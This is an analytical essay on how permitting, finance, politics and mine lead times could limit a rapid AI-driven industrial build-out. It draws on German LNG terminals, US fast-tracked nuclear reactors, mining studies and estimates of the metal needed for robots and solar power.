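Both sides often debate industry in general, but the answer probably differs between a solar farm and a chip factory. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes that they precisely define a particular technology, state what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and then estimate the time or resources needed to build the technology. Varying the assumptions about AI would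 show which ones affect the estimate.

People have sometimes worked out what is possible long before anyone built it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before the first rocket reached space. Epoch AI concedes that it chose successful examples like this one. Such calculations are also better for showing that a design could work than for predicting when it will be built.

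Epoch AI could think of only one public attempt of the proposed kind. In it, Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that the system could double within weeks. Doubling in eight weeks would require an energy payback time of under twelve weeks, compared with one to four years for current panels. The result therefore depends on whether such a stripped-down design would work, which engineers could start testing now.

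## The case that approvals, finance and politics cause most of the delay

People who hold the third position think that most of a project's lead time goes to steps such as securing land, getting permission to build and finding a lender. Even a stripped-down solar system that could double within weeks would still need all three. On this view, the same plant can open years earlier in one country than in another, depending on the law and on how badly the government wants it. Better engineering would then do little to shorten lead times, and projects would seldom run up against physical limits.

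Politicians and company founders state this view more bluntly than researchers do. When Germany opened its first import terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG) in 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the pace "the new German speed" and an example for other projects, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Speedy LNG terminal opening should set pace for infrastructure modernisation*. Yasir Arafat, president of the American reactor company Aalo Atomics, said in a Department of Energy press release (2026) that "the hardest problem in nuclear was never the physics" and that the country had forgotten how to build. Many governments seem to agree at least in part, as Manalo notes that many of the main mining countries have introduced permitting reforms in the past three or four years.

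This position can be tested without AGI. If approval takes most of the time, a project approved in weeks should open years earlier than usual. Otherwise, it should soon be held up by something else.

### How long reviews take

American federal agencies have to study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. The full study is an environmental impact statement, and projects with smaller effects need only a shorter environmental assessment. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5 years. In 2023 Congress set limits of two years for a statement and one year for an assessment, though agencies can extend them. In 2024 the European Union gave authorities 27 months to decide on permits for mines it considers strategic.

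These reviews are long, but much shorter than the sixteen-year average lead time of a mine. The 29 mines in Manalo's study that have completed feasibility studies but not opened have an expected lead time of nearly 30 years, about five times the figure for the 1990s. Manalo attributes the increase largely to permitting, but part of it probably comes from the sample. The study covers mines discovered since 1990, so a mine that opened in 1999 can have taken nine years at most, while one that still hasn't opened could have been discovered more than thirty years ago. This would have raised the average even if permitting had stayed the same.

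Congress went further for chip fabs, and in October 2024 it exempted certain subsidised fabs from federal environmental review altogether. The exemption is a poor test of the institutional position, because companies had already started building most of the large fabs. It also did not address other causes of delay. In February 2025 Intel postponed the opening of its first Ohio fab, under construction since 2022, to 2030 or 2031, citing weak demand and a need to control spending.

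### Germany's gas terminals

Germany's LNG terminals are a better test, because the country built several similar ones under one law. Each is a chartered ship that takes LNG from tankers, turns it back into gas and pumps it ashore. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the government wanted them quickly to replace Russian gas.

The bill appeared on 10 May 2022, and both chambers had approved it by 20 May. *Hydrogen infrastructure on a detour*, by Holtermann and Lang, explains that at six named locations it allowed authorities to waive the environmental impact assessment and the public hearing, shorten the time for objections and let builders start early. Opponents could sue only in the Federal Administrative Court, with no appeal, and filing a lawsuit no longer halted the work automatically.

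The first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, opened on 17 December 2022, less than ten months after the invasion. Global Construction Review's *‘Free from Russia’s grip’* reports that the state's environment minister, Olaf Lies, said planning, approval and building were running at eight times the normal speed. That would put the normal time at six or seven years. Niedersachsen Ports' *Wilhelmshaven* reports that the port authority built the jetty in 194 days and finished it in mid-November. Work must therefore have begun in early May, before parliament had passed the law, so the government's determination evidently mattered as well as the new rules.

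Fast approval saved so much time at Wilhelmshaven partly because there was relatively little to build. Niedersachsen Ports added the new berth to an existing cargo facility, and the most complicated equipment arrived on the ship.

Two later terminals took much longer. In December 2022, S&P Global (2022) reported that a second terminal at Wilhelmshaven and one at Stade, near Hamburg, were due by the end of 2023. The second Wilhelmshaven terminal opened in May 2025. It needed pipelines under the seabed and a new jetty 1.5 kilometres offshore, in some of Europe's strongest tidal currents. COMPRESSORtech2's *Germany brings third floating LNG terminal online* (2025) says the whole project took two and a half years, less than half the usual time for large LNG projects. The comparison slightly favours the floating terminal, because a large terminal on land needs storage tanks and a gas plant that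 a floating one carries on board.

At Stade, the port authority finished the jetty on schedule and the ship arrived in March 2024. The state-owned operator and its local partner then fell out and both cancelled their contracts, as heise online's *LNG terminal in Stade apparently on the brink of collapse* reported. The operator chartered the ship to someone else. It did not agree to finish the terminal itself until November 2025, according to Baird Maritime's *DET takes over completion of Stade floating LNG terminal*. LNG Industry's *DET commissions fourth LNG terminal* dates the opening to 16 November 2026, almost three years late and four and a half years after the law passed. The floating terminal was supposed to fill the gap until a permanent one opened on land in 2026. The permanent terminal is still being planned, according to Radio Hamburg's *Erstes Gas soll in Stader LNG-Terminal fließen*.

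The law therefore removed much the same obstacle at all three sites, but their timelines ranged from under ten months to four and a half years. Difficult marine construction explains at least some of the delay at the second terminal, and a commercial dispute explains most of the delay at the third. The dispute fits the broad claim that institutions cause most delay, but not the narrower claim that permits are the main problem.

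### A uranium mine approved in two weeks

In May 2025 the US Interior Department tried something similar for mining. It set a 14-day limit on an emergency environmental review of Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah. The department had said that such a review normally takes up to a year. It announced the review on 14 May and approved the mine less than two weeks later, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction set to start at Velvet-Wood project*. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called the decision "a turning point" in the Bureau of Land Management's *Interior Department approves Utah uranium-vanadium mine to strengthen US mineral security*.

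The owner, Anfield Energy, still needed approval from the state of Utah. World Nuclear News' *Anfield breaks ground at Utah uranium mine* reported that the company broke ground on 6 November 2025, weeks after receiving the final state construction permit. If the federal review had taken a full year, building could have started in May 2026, so the fast review saved about six months. The mine would have spent the rest of that year waiting for Utah anyway.

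Anfield then had to wait for a permit from the federal explosives bureau before it could begin blasting underground, in August 2026. By then it had repaired the first 700 feet of the entrance tunnel, according to *Anfield Energy Conducts First Velvet-Wood Underground Blast in Roughly Four Decades* (Lacostales, 2026). Much of the mine was still flooded, so the company planned 60 days of tests on its water treatment, then about three weeks of pumping to clear the rest of the tunnel and two to three months for the wider workings. *Anfield Advances Velvet-Wood Toward Active Dewatering* (Anfield Energy, 2026) gives the second week of November as the target for starting to discharge treated water, provided that Utah's water regulator agreed. On that schedule, pumping would end in January or February 2027 at the earliest, though Anfield had originally hoped to restart production by the end of 2026.

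The company also wants to raise at least $50 million to reopen its closed Shootaring Canyon mill, where it plans to process the ore, according to Tomesco (2026), in *SW US*.

Fifteen months after federal approval, Anfield had not produced any ore at Velvet-Wood, which should have been an easy case. The mine had produced uranium from 1979 to 1984 (Nuclear News, *Anfield Energy to start construction of Utah uranium mine*, 2025), so nobody had to discover the deposit or dig the first tunnels. Some of the delay after approval came from other agencies and from finance, and some from pumping out and repairing a mine that had been closed for forty years.

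### Test reactors by the Fourth of July

The same month, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to get at least three advanced reactors to criticality by 4 July 2026. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction is self-sustaining. The department could authorise these test reactors itself, without the full licensing process that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies to commercial plants.

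Four reactors met the deadline. Antares Nuclear's went critical on 4 June, Valar Atomics' and Deployable Energy's later that month, and Aalo's on the deadline day. Three were in the original pilot programme, while Deployable's was in a separate scheme. Aalo took eight months from breaking ground to going critical, excluding earlier design work. That is still very fast for an industry in which development typically takes a decade, according to Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*.

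None of the four was a power plant. The Antares and Aalo tests ran at "zero power", meaning the reaction sustained itself but released almost no energy. John Wagner, who directs the laboratory that hosted the Antares reactor, wrote "This is not electricity generation" in a post quoted by Power Magazine. Another participant, Radiant, expected to miss the deadline and did not plan to generate electricity during its summer tests, according to NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026). After the Antares test, the Department of Energy (2026) said later reactors could produce electricity "in 2027 and beyond". *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) cites experts who think it could be years before small reactors supply a meaningful amount of electricity.

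According to Breakthrough Journal, the programme's main value is that it brings back prototypes. American companies largely stopped building them because large reactors were expensive and regulation added to the cost. The first commercial plant then became the first real test of a design, and problems appeared when they were most expensive to fix. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, builders repeatedly had to stop work, solve a problem and sometimes ask the regulator to approve the change.

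If engineers learn mainly by running things, slow approvals also slow their learning. Suppose building and testing a prototype takes one year. A company can complete two rounds in a decade if each approval takes four years, or eight if it takes three months, which gives it four times as many rounds to learn from. Slow approvals can therefore make a technology look inherently slow to develop.

A company with a prototype still needs a commercial licence, fuel, factories, trained workers, customers and finance to sell electricity. The pilot is good evidence that approval had been delaying test reactors, but it doesn't yet show how much sooner a commercial plant will open.

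### What reviews accomplish

Some of the time that fast approval saves would have gone to useful review. The law firm Fieldfisher explains that approving an LNG terminal in Germany often takes years because officials have to examine technical safety, environmental effects and public concerns. A careful review can reveal a hazard while it is still easy to avoid, and can give a government time to ask whether it needs the project. When the Wilhelmshaven terminal opened, Clean Energy Wire cited a media report that the German economy ministry thought the country could have significantly more import capacity than it needed if companies completed every planned terminal.

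Reviews also give people a project would harm a chance to object, and those people may not give up if the government removes that chance. In Germany, environmentalists took legal action against the first Wilhelmshaven terminal as work began, according to DW's *Habeck* (2022). That terminal opened anyway. On the Baltic coast, lawyers for the state government argued that the fast-track law did not cover another terminal and called for a full environmental assessment. A municipality went to court to stop that terminal's pipeline, Bloomberg's *German LNG Terminal Risks Delayed Start After Local Pushback* (2023) reported. In Ecuador, the government revoked the Loma Larga gold mine's licence after protests, four months after issuing it. Manalo concludes that communities and Indigenous groups will continue to have a decisive influence, whatever reforms governments pass.

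Skipping a full review can save time on average even if it makes a long stoppage more likely. Suppose a full review takes 24 months and an emergency review takes one, but the emergency review raises the chance that a lawsuit or protest will stop the project for 48 months. The emergency review saves 23 months, so it would have to raise that chance by more than about 48 percentage points to cause a net delay on average. A government that cared only about speed would therefore often be right to take the risk, unless projects were likely to be cancelled for good. But this calculation leaves out harm to people living nearby, such as water pollution from a mine, because lead times don't measure it.

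### What AI would change

AI can write and check permit documents, and it could help officials read thousands of public comments. It would help less with a survey of nesting birds, which has to wait for the nesting season. A community deciding whether to accept a mine may want several meetings, and time to see how a similar mine has affected its neighbours. Courts have to give each side time to respond, but some court delay comes from a backlog of cases, which AI could help clear if the law allowed it.

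Project opponents would have the same AI tools. If these cut the time needed to prepare a legal objection from weeks to an afternoon, an agency that had to answer every objection might end up slower than before.

An industrial explosion would also multiply permit applications. If industry doubled every year and each new plant needed its own permit, agencies would receive 128 times as many after seven years. Human officials who had to approve each one would delay construction, however good their software was. Governments could avoid this by approving a standard factory design once, opening whole zones to industry or letting AI decide routine cases. No physical limit prevents these reforms, but voters or courts might reject them.

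If automated industry were as profitable as Binder expects, each year of delay would cost owners and governments far more than it does now, so they would have a strong incentive to shorten delays. Germany changed its procedures within weeks because it feared a winter without enough gas. Even if institutions cause most of the delay, growth won't necessarily be slow. If delays depend mostly on political will, they could persist for decades or shrink very quickly once enough people want them to.

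### Authoritarian states and competition

If getting permission causes most of the delay, governments that need less of it from their citizens should build faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a country could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. It could take land without long negotiations, overrule objectors and keep consumption low to invest more. Low consumption would matter a great deal, because investment takes up well over half of output in Binder's fastest scenarios.

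The size of the advantage would depend on whether democracies lose time once or in every round of building. Suppose two countries can both double their output every year, but one spends two years debating before it starts. From then on, it would have a quarter of the other's output. If it instead started at the same time but approvals stretched each doubling to eighteen months, it would have a quarter of the other's output after six years and a sixteenth after twelve. A country that debated the rules once and then approved similar factories quickly would do much better in the long run than one that reviewed each factory from scratch.

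One reply is Binder's argument that competition would force cautious governments to follow. It applies within countries too, since an American state that banned the robots would lose the industry and its profits to a neighbouring state. Governments that held back would also see their rivals gain military power, because an automated economy could produce more of every kind of weapon than they could.

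This reply makes a lasting authoritarian advantage less likely, but only if other governments react early enough. Central control also might not produce a well-run economy. A commenter on the podcast page doubts that even a superintelligent planner could easily learn what people want without market prices.

Germany's experience partly supports Binder, since a democracy with independent courts passed its law ten days after the bill appeared. But that law covered a few named sites during an emergency that most people could recognise. To keep up with a rival that was doubling its industry every year, a government would have to relax the rules for most kinds of factory, mine and power plant, and persuade people living nearby to accept the change.

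## Why a new mine takes ten to twenty years

Velvet-Wood had been mined before. A company opening a new mine first has to find a deposit and work out whether it is worth mining, and these steps take most of the time. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024), an S&P Global study supported by the US National Mining Association, gives the average length of each stage for 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023.

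| Metal (number of mines) | Exploration and studies | Decision to build | Construction to start-up | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (70) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| Zinc (9) | 11.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| All (127) | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

Average lead times differ by little more than two years between metals, but individual mines took from six to 32 years. If robots could build a mine instantly, the average lead time would fall by only 15%. The first stage accounts for three-quarters of the total, but it includes most of the permitting and any years in which the deposit lay idle, as well as exploration.

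### From a prospect to a feasibility study

Cadia Hill, a gold and copper mine in Australia, is a good example of what companies do in those years because its owner, Newcrest, hardly paused. *Mineral Deposit Economics*, Long's presentation for the US Geological Survey, describes the project step by step. Newcrest began drilling in September 1992, and the sixth hole hit ore. Between April 1993 and January 1994 the company drilled 64 holes, 100 by 150 metres apart, to find out how large the deposit was. It later reduced the spacing to 50 by 50 metres, because the ore contained so little gold that small errors in the estimate would matter. The tighter grid needs six times as many holes over the same area.

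Crews drill in rounds because geologists use the results of one round to place the holes in the next. Between rounds they wait for laboratories to analyse the rock, and severe winters or rainy seasons may limit drilling to part of the year. Exploration can therefore take several seasons even when nobody is idle. If drilling were very cheap, a company could drill a tight grid of holes straight away and accept that many would hit worthless rock. At today's costs that would be ruinous, because so few prospects become mines. The mining company Rio Tinto historically needed about 3,000 prospect ideas to get one mine, a number it later reduced to 2,000.

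The company then has to do a feasibility study to settle how to dig and process the ore, where the water and power will come from, and whether the mine will make money. Newcrest planned to process 204 million tonnes at a cost of $5.15 a tonne, for revenue of $9.08 a tonne. That would leave about $800 million over the life of the mine, which would cost $320 million to build. If operating costs were 15% higher, about $640 million would be left and the mine would still make money. If they were 50% higher, only about $280 million would be left, less than the cost of construction.

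Early scoping studies typically have a margin of error of 35% to 50%, according to S&P Global (2026), while a feasibility study aims for about 15%. Many projects never reach a feasibility study. Of the 573 copper studies in S&P Global's sample, 263 are scoping studies and only 155 are feasibility studies.

### Permits, finance and construction

Newcrest hired consultants for its environmental study in late 1994, filed a 1,000-page report a year later and received consent in September 1996, after public hearings. American mines often wait longer. Manalo (2023) puts permitting at seven to ten years in the United States and about two in Canada and Australia. The Breakthrough Institute's *Getting Critical Minerals Right* disputes the American figure and argues that such long waits are outliers among high-profile projects. Federal agencies completed 37 environmental impact statements for mines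 between 2010 and 2018. These took 4.3 years on average, and three-quarters took less than six.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The 4.3-year figure covers the time from an agency's formal notice to its decision, so it excludes earlier preparation, state permits and lawsuits. At the Rosemont copper project in Arizona, the Forest Service gave notice in March 2008 and published its environmental impact statement in December 2013. Public comments then raised doubts about some of the measurements behind the statement, and the agency did not approve the mine's revised plan until March 2019.

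A mine can have a long lead time even when it gets its permit quickly. Michigan issued a permit for the Eagle nickel and copper mine just over a year after its feasibility study, but the mine took 12 years from discovery to production.

Raising money usually takes less time than getting permits, but it can stop a project for years. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines went through several owners who struggled to raise money, and 12 years of its 29-year lead time fell between the end of the feasibility studies and the start of production. Manalo (2024) describes similar trouble at Bystrinskoye, a Russian copper mine. Its feasibility study was finished in 2011, and it opened in 2018, 32 years after its discovery.

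At Cadia Hill, Newcrest started building within days of receiving consent. It shipped its first copper concentrate less than 22 months later and reached planned capacity five weeks after that. Reaching capacity can take far longer at a mine with difficult ore.

### Why the published averages disagree

In the July 2026 edition of the S&P study, Manalo reports an average lead time of 14 years for the 203 operating mines. Including the 29 unopened mines, which have expected lead times of nearly 30 years, raises the average to the widely quoted 16. The International Energy Agency's figure of almost 17 years comes from only 35 projects that opened between 2010 and 2019, according to the Mining Association of Canada's *2023 Report* (2023).

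Counting unopened mines makes a much larger difference for individual countries. Bonakdarpour and colleagues first counted only mines that had opened, then added 141 that had not. They assumed a mine would open in 2030 if its owner gave no date. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

| Country | Opened mines: average years (number) | Unopened mines added | Average with both | Implied average for unopened mines |
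|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 (3) | 10 | 29 | 34 |
| Canada | 16 (11) | 19 | 27 | 33 |
| Australia | 15 (11) | 18 | 20 | 23 |

The United States therefore goes from the fastest of the three countries to the slowest. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gives another S&P figure for the United States, 19.1 years, and its worldwide sample has only 20 unopened mines.

Neither method gives a typical lead time. Leaving out unopened mines makes the average too short, because slow projects are the most likely to be left out. Including unopened mines with assumed dates mixes in projects that may never open. Three mines are also too few to represent the United States. Bonakdarpour and colleagues write that only three have opened there since 2002, but Long counts 17 new American metal mines between 2000 and 2010, which took two to 17 years to permit. Most of the gap is probably there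 because Manalo left out mines without good records of their milestones.

### How much of the rise since the 1990s is real

Manalo finds that lead times nearly tripled, from about six years for mines that opened in the 1990s to 17.8 years for those that opened between 2020 and 2024. Much of that rise would appear even if mines took no longer to develop than before, because the study leaves out mines discovered before a cut-off date (1990 in the 2026 edition). A mine that opened in the 1990s is therefore counted only if it took less than ten years.

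A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose companies find the same number of deposits every year, and each deposit takes between 5 and 25 years to become a mine, with every duration equally likely. The true average is always 15 years. But if the sample only includes deposits discovered from 1990 onwards, mines that opened in the 1990s would have an average lead time of 6.3 years. The average would rise to 11.1 years for openings in 2005–09 and 15 years for those from 2015 onwards. That increase of almost nine years is about three-quarters of the published rise. Manalo gives no cut-off date for the 2025 edition, which includes Russian mines found in the late 1980s. If the sample started in 1985, the 1990s average would be 8 years, and the cut-off would still produce more than half of the published rise.

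A smaller increase remains. Manalo finds an average of 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–09 and 17.9 for those that opened in 2020–23. The sample includes at least one deposit from 1986 and probably goes back to 1980, as the 2023 edition did. With a 1980 cut-off, the earlier group would be missing only mines that took more than about 25 years. If a tenth of the later mines had taken 30 years, leaving them out would lower the later group's average to 16.6, still almost four years above the earlier group's. The later group is small, though, so a few unusually slow mines could account for part of the difference.

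A better method is to follow all the deposits found in one decade and record what share became mines within ten years, twenty years and so on. MinEx Consulting's *Time delay between discovery and development* (2017) does this with 4,676 discoveries made since 1950. Fewer of the recent discoveries have become mines, and those that did took longer. The average delay is now about 20 years. So lead times have probably lengthened, but there is no good evidence that they have tripled.

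### Resolution and Loma Larga

The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona lies about two kilometres underground. Geologists found it in 1995, and the owners, Rio Tinto and BHP, began the permitting process in 2013. They also needed federal land that Native American tribes consider sacred. In 2014 Congress passed a law allowing a land exchange, but agencies later rescinded and paused permits, and opponents sued. In March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to stop the exchange, and Resolution Copper then announced that it was complete.

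Resolution still isn't ready to open after those thirteen years, which people who blame permits often cite. In 2021 Resolution Copper expected a detailed feasibility study to take several years, and construction to take about ten more after the decision to invest. Even if officials had approved everything on the first day in 2013, the mine would probably be opening only around now, three decades after its discovery.

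The dispute also delayed the physical work. Rio Tinto can now drill the 30% of the deposit it couldn't reach before, according to Miningmx's *Rio Tinto eyes Arizona copper mine by mid-2030s*. In August, Resolution Copper awarded drilling contracts that last two and a half years, but the final decision to invest still depends on more data, state permits and the partners' approval (Resolution Copper, 2026). If that decision came at the end of drilling, in early 2029, and construction took ten years, the mine would open in 2039. Rio Tinto's target of the mid-2030s therefore requires faster construction or considerable overlap between drilling and construction. Some work already overlaps, as contractors are fitting out two shafts 7,000 feet deep. Rio Tinto put another $144 million into engineering and underground work in November, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Rio Tinto injects $144M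 into Resolution Copper after land battle win* (2026).

Loma Larga, the Ecuadorian gold project that lost its licence in October 2025, has no expected opening date. It lies near an important source of water for the region, and Indigenous groups, farmers and local authorities opposed it. Manalo has removed it from the S&P list. Average lead times exclude cancelled mines, so they leave out the most serious effect of local opposition.

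### Years in which a deposit sits idle

Most discoveries never become mines, and many of the rest wait for a better price. Richard Schodde, who runs MinEx Consulting, gave uranium as an example in a talk reported in The Northern Miner's *PDAC*. A company that found a deposit in 1977, late in a price boom, would not have developed it until the next boom, thirty years later. Low prices similarly delayed the development of nickel deposits found in the 1980s and 1990s.

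MinEx Consulting's *The fingerprint of a successful discovery* (2025) examines 250 copper and gold projects at the prefeasibility or feasibility stage and finds that 52% have stalled. Half of those stalled because they would not make enough money, and the other half for environmental, social or governance reasons. If that share is typical, projects spend about half their time at these stages stalled. Mines that eventually open must spend a smaller share of their time stalled, because hopeless projects stay on such a list for decades and raise the average.

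A project can sit idle for more than one reason. MinEx Consulting's *Key issues affecting the time delay between discovery and development* (2014) attributed 23% of recent copper project delays to cost overruns, 21% to poor economics, 15% to a lack of infrastructure and 15% to social issues. Robots that made construction much cheaper would help with at least the first two, but they would not have helped Tampakan, a Philippine copper and gold deposit, during the 12 years when its province banned open-pit mining.

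S&P Global's *New major copper discoveries remain scarce; late-stage assets drive growth* (2025) lists 258 major copper deposits found between 1990 and 2024, of which 162 are not yet producing. If demand boomed, companies could develop these without searching for new deposits, but they would still have to finish feasibility studies for 134 of them.

### What the fastest mines have in common

Cadia Hill went from discovery to full production in less than six years. The ore was shallow and chemically simple, and there was already infrastructure nearby. The discovery was good enough for Newcrest to raise money easily, and the company soon made the project its first priority. Building the mine quickly required no new technology, but few undeveloped deposits have all of these advantages.

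The Deep Dive's *US, Canada Among The Slowest In Mine Development Timelines, New Report Shows* lists Ghana, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Laos among the countries with the shortest average mine lead times, at roughly 10 to 15 years. Manalo attributes the difference between Africa and Canada partly to Canada's stricter rules and partly to geology, since African deposits tend to be shallower.

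In Schodde's data, which go back to 1950, gold mines took 7.1 years in Australia, Canada, the United States and Chile, and 9.8 years elsewhere. Copper mines took 13 years in those four countries, about half as long as in the rest of the world. Light regulation therefore can't be the whole explanation for short lead times. Lenders and owners presumably commit money sooner where they trust the law to protect it.

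Existing infrastructure can help too. Copper deposits near existing mines opened almost three years sooner than those in new areas, although gold deposits showed no such difference. Manalo excluded satellite mines, which share a larger mine's roads and processing plant, so the S&P averages leave out some of the quickest additions to supply.

### Causes of delay by stage

The table compares Cadia Hill with slow cases and gives the main causes of delay at each stage.

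| Stage | Cadia Hill | A slow case | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling out the deposit | 9 months for the first grid | Resolution: still drilling 31 years after discovery | Physical processes, access to land, supply of rigs |
| Studies and permits | 2 years 8 months | Rosemont: 11 years for federal approval | Permission, thinking work, seasonal measurements |
| Finance and the decision to build | Days after consent | Celestial: most of the 12 years after its feasibility studies | Money, which depends on prices |
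| Construction and ramp-up | 23 months | Resolution: about 10 years expected | Labour, equipment, physical processes |

Physical work probably accounts for only a few years at a shallow deposit like Cadia Hill, and that time would be hard to cut without a different way of drilling or digging. It could take much longer at a deposit as deep as Resolution, where crews have to sink shafts and dig tunnels to reach the ore. Most of the remaining years in a typical lead time are spent waiting for permission, money or better prices. High demand could end the waits for money and better prices fairly quickly, but it would not by itself make a community accept a mine.

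## Whether a fast build-out needs new mines

If a new mine takes ten to twenty years, a fast build-out has to begin with metal from existing mines and smelters. How long that metal would last depends on how much of it the new machines contain and how fast demand for the machines grows.

### Metal for a hundred million robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A hundred million a year would be more than 6,000 times as many, but at 60 kg each they would weigh only 6 million tonnes in total.

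The US Geological Survey (USGS) gives 2025 output as 1,900 million tonnes of raw steel (Tuck 2026, *Iron and Steel*), 74 million tonnes of aluminium (Merrill 2026, *Aluminum*) and 23 million tonnes of mined copper (Flanagan 2026, *Copper*). The last two columns of the table assume that a robot contains 25 kg of steel, 20 kg of aluminium, 5 kg of copper and 10 kg of everything else, which is a guess for illustration.

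| Metal | World output, 2025 (million tonnes) | Share needed if robots were made only of this metal | Needed with the assumed mix (million tonnes) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1,900 | 0.3% | 2.5 | 0.1% |
| Aluminium | 74 | 8% | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Copper | 23 | 26% | 0.5 | 2.2% |

It would therefore take far more robots to put much strain on the supply of these metals. S&P Global reports an estimate that 10 billion humanoids operating by 2040 would require another 16.5 million tonnes of copper, about 70% of what mines produced in 2025.

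Parts would run short much sooner. Humanoids need precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any reducers. Making more would require new factories but hardly any extra ore.

### Metal for new power generation

Powering the robots would take much more metal than building them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts a robot's electricity use at about 1 kW, so a hundred million robots running continuously would use 0.1 terawatts (TW, a thousand gigawatts). A solar panel at a sunny site averages about 16% of its peak output, so the robots would need panels with about 0.6 TW of peak capacity. If a solar farm built today contains about three tonnes of copper per megawatt of peak capacity, a round figure that varies with the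 design, the panels would need 1.9 million tonnes of copper, almost four times as much as the robots contain.

The world uses about 18 TW of power from all sources. Supplying another 18 TW with solar farms like today's would take around 340 million tonnes of copper, or almost 15 years of mine output, not counting batteries and new grid equipment. Binder estimates that the minimal solar system described earlier would take just under 16 million tonnes, or about eight months of output.

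The minimal system needs so little because Binder designs every part to be as light as possible and to last only a year. The panel is a thin plastic film that robots would roll out on the ground and staple down. Each square metre needs about 24 grams of copper, mostly in thin cables and in a liquid-cooled converter that raises the voltage. The table gives Binder's estimates, in millions of tonnes, of the materials needed for three sizes of system. Reserves are what miners could extract profitably today.

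| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | World reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 87,000 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 980 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 140 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 6.3 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 95 |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 240 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.19 at most |

Reserves of iodine and caesium would run out first, at around 100 TW. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium. Comparing needs with reserves shows whether enough metal exists, but not whether mines could deliver it in time. The smallest system needs more nickel than the 3.7 million tonnes the world mines in a year. It also needs aluminium, which the table leaves out. Binder's figure for a 1,000 km power line is 2.9 grams of aluminium per watt, so 18 TW would take about 52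 million tonnes, or 70% of a year's smelter output.

Since each part lasts only a year, robots would also have to replace the whole system annually. Maintaining 18 TW would take 1.6 million tonnes of new copper a year if they recovered 90% of the copper from old panels and cables, or 8 million tonnes if they recovered half.

Nobody has built this system, and its panels use a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make at scale, so its real copper use could easily be several times the estimate. Even at five times the estimate, it would need less than a quarter of the copper that today's designs do.

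A less speculative way to save copper is to use aluminium instead, as most overhead power lines already do. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an aluminium conductor is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current but weighs half as much, and motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times larger. Replacing all the copper in 18 TW of today's solar farms would take about 170 million tonnes of aluminium. That is a little over two years of smelter output, while the copper it would replace is almost 15 years of mine output. Smelting the aluminium at 15 megawatt-hours a tonne would use about as much electricity as the finished solar farms would generate in six days. Some parts would still need copper, so the actual saving would be smaller.

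### Supplies that need no new mine

The largest quick source of metal is the supply that now goes into other products. In the United States, buildings take 42% of copper products and transport takes 18%. Refineries worldwide produced 29 million tonnes of copper in 2025, including copper from scrap. If the rest of the world used copper in the same proportions, buildings and transport would take about 17 million tonnes of that. Construction and cars take at least 46% of American steel, and the same share worldwide would be about 870 million tonnes. Shares differ between countries, and some of these uses, such as wiring for new factories, would be part of the build-out anyway.

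Diverting the metal requires no changes at the mine, but manufacturers have to make different products from it. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Meanwhile, people would have fewer new cars and homes.

Binder tests a related idea in the model of the transition from today's economy, and finds that letting people delay buying durable goods barely speeds up growth, because such goods make up less than 2% of consumption. But that model measures goods in dollars, and giving up cars could free a lot of copper without freeing much of the economy's spending.

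Binder also lets the planner scrap existing buildings and machines and reuse their parts. Doing so brings forward the doubling of energy output by a few months at most, even if robots recover an unrealistically large share of the value. People still need most of the roughly $50 trillion in American fixed assets, and much of what a fast-growing economy could spare is housing, which isn't much use for building factories.

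Scrapping could matter more for copper alone. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* says nearly all of it is still in use. Recovering 1% of that each year would provide 8 million tonnes, about a third of annual mine output. Robots might make it worthwhile to strip old cables, but rewiring occupied buildings would be slow and unpopular.

Ordinary recycling provides less new metal than its share of supply suggests. Scrap makes up about 30% of the American copper supply, but in 2025 recyclers recovered 760,000 tonnes from factory offcuts, which mines had supplied shortly before, and only 160,000 tonnes from discarded products. There is room to recycle more, and Metal Radar's *Global copper market in 302kt surplus in Jan-Feb 2026* (2026) reports that copper refined from scrap rose by 17% in those two months, mainly because of China. The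 IEA (International Energy Agency) estimates that more recycling could reduce the need for new copper mines by 40% by 2050 if governments keep their climate pledges.

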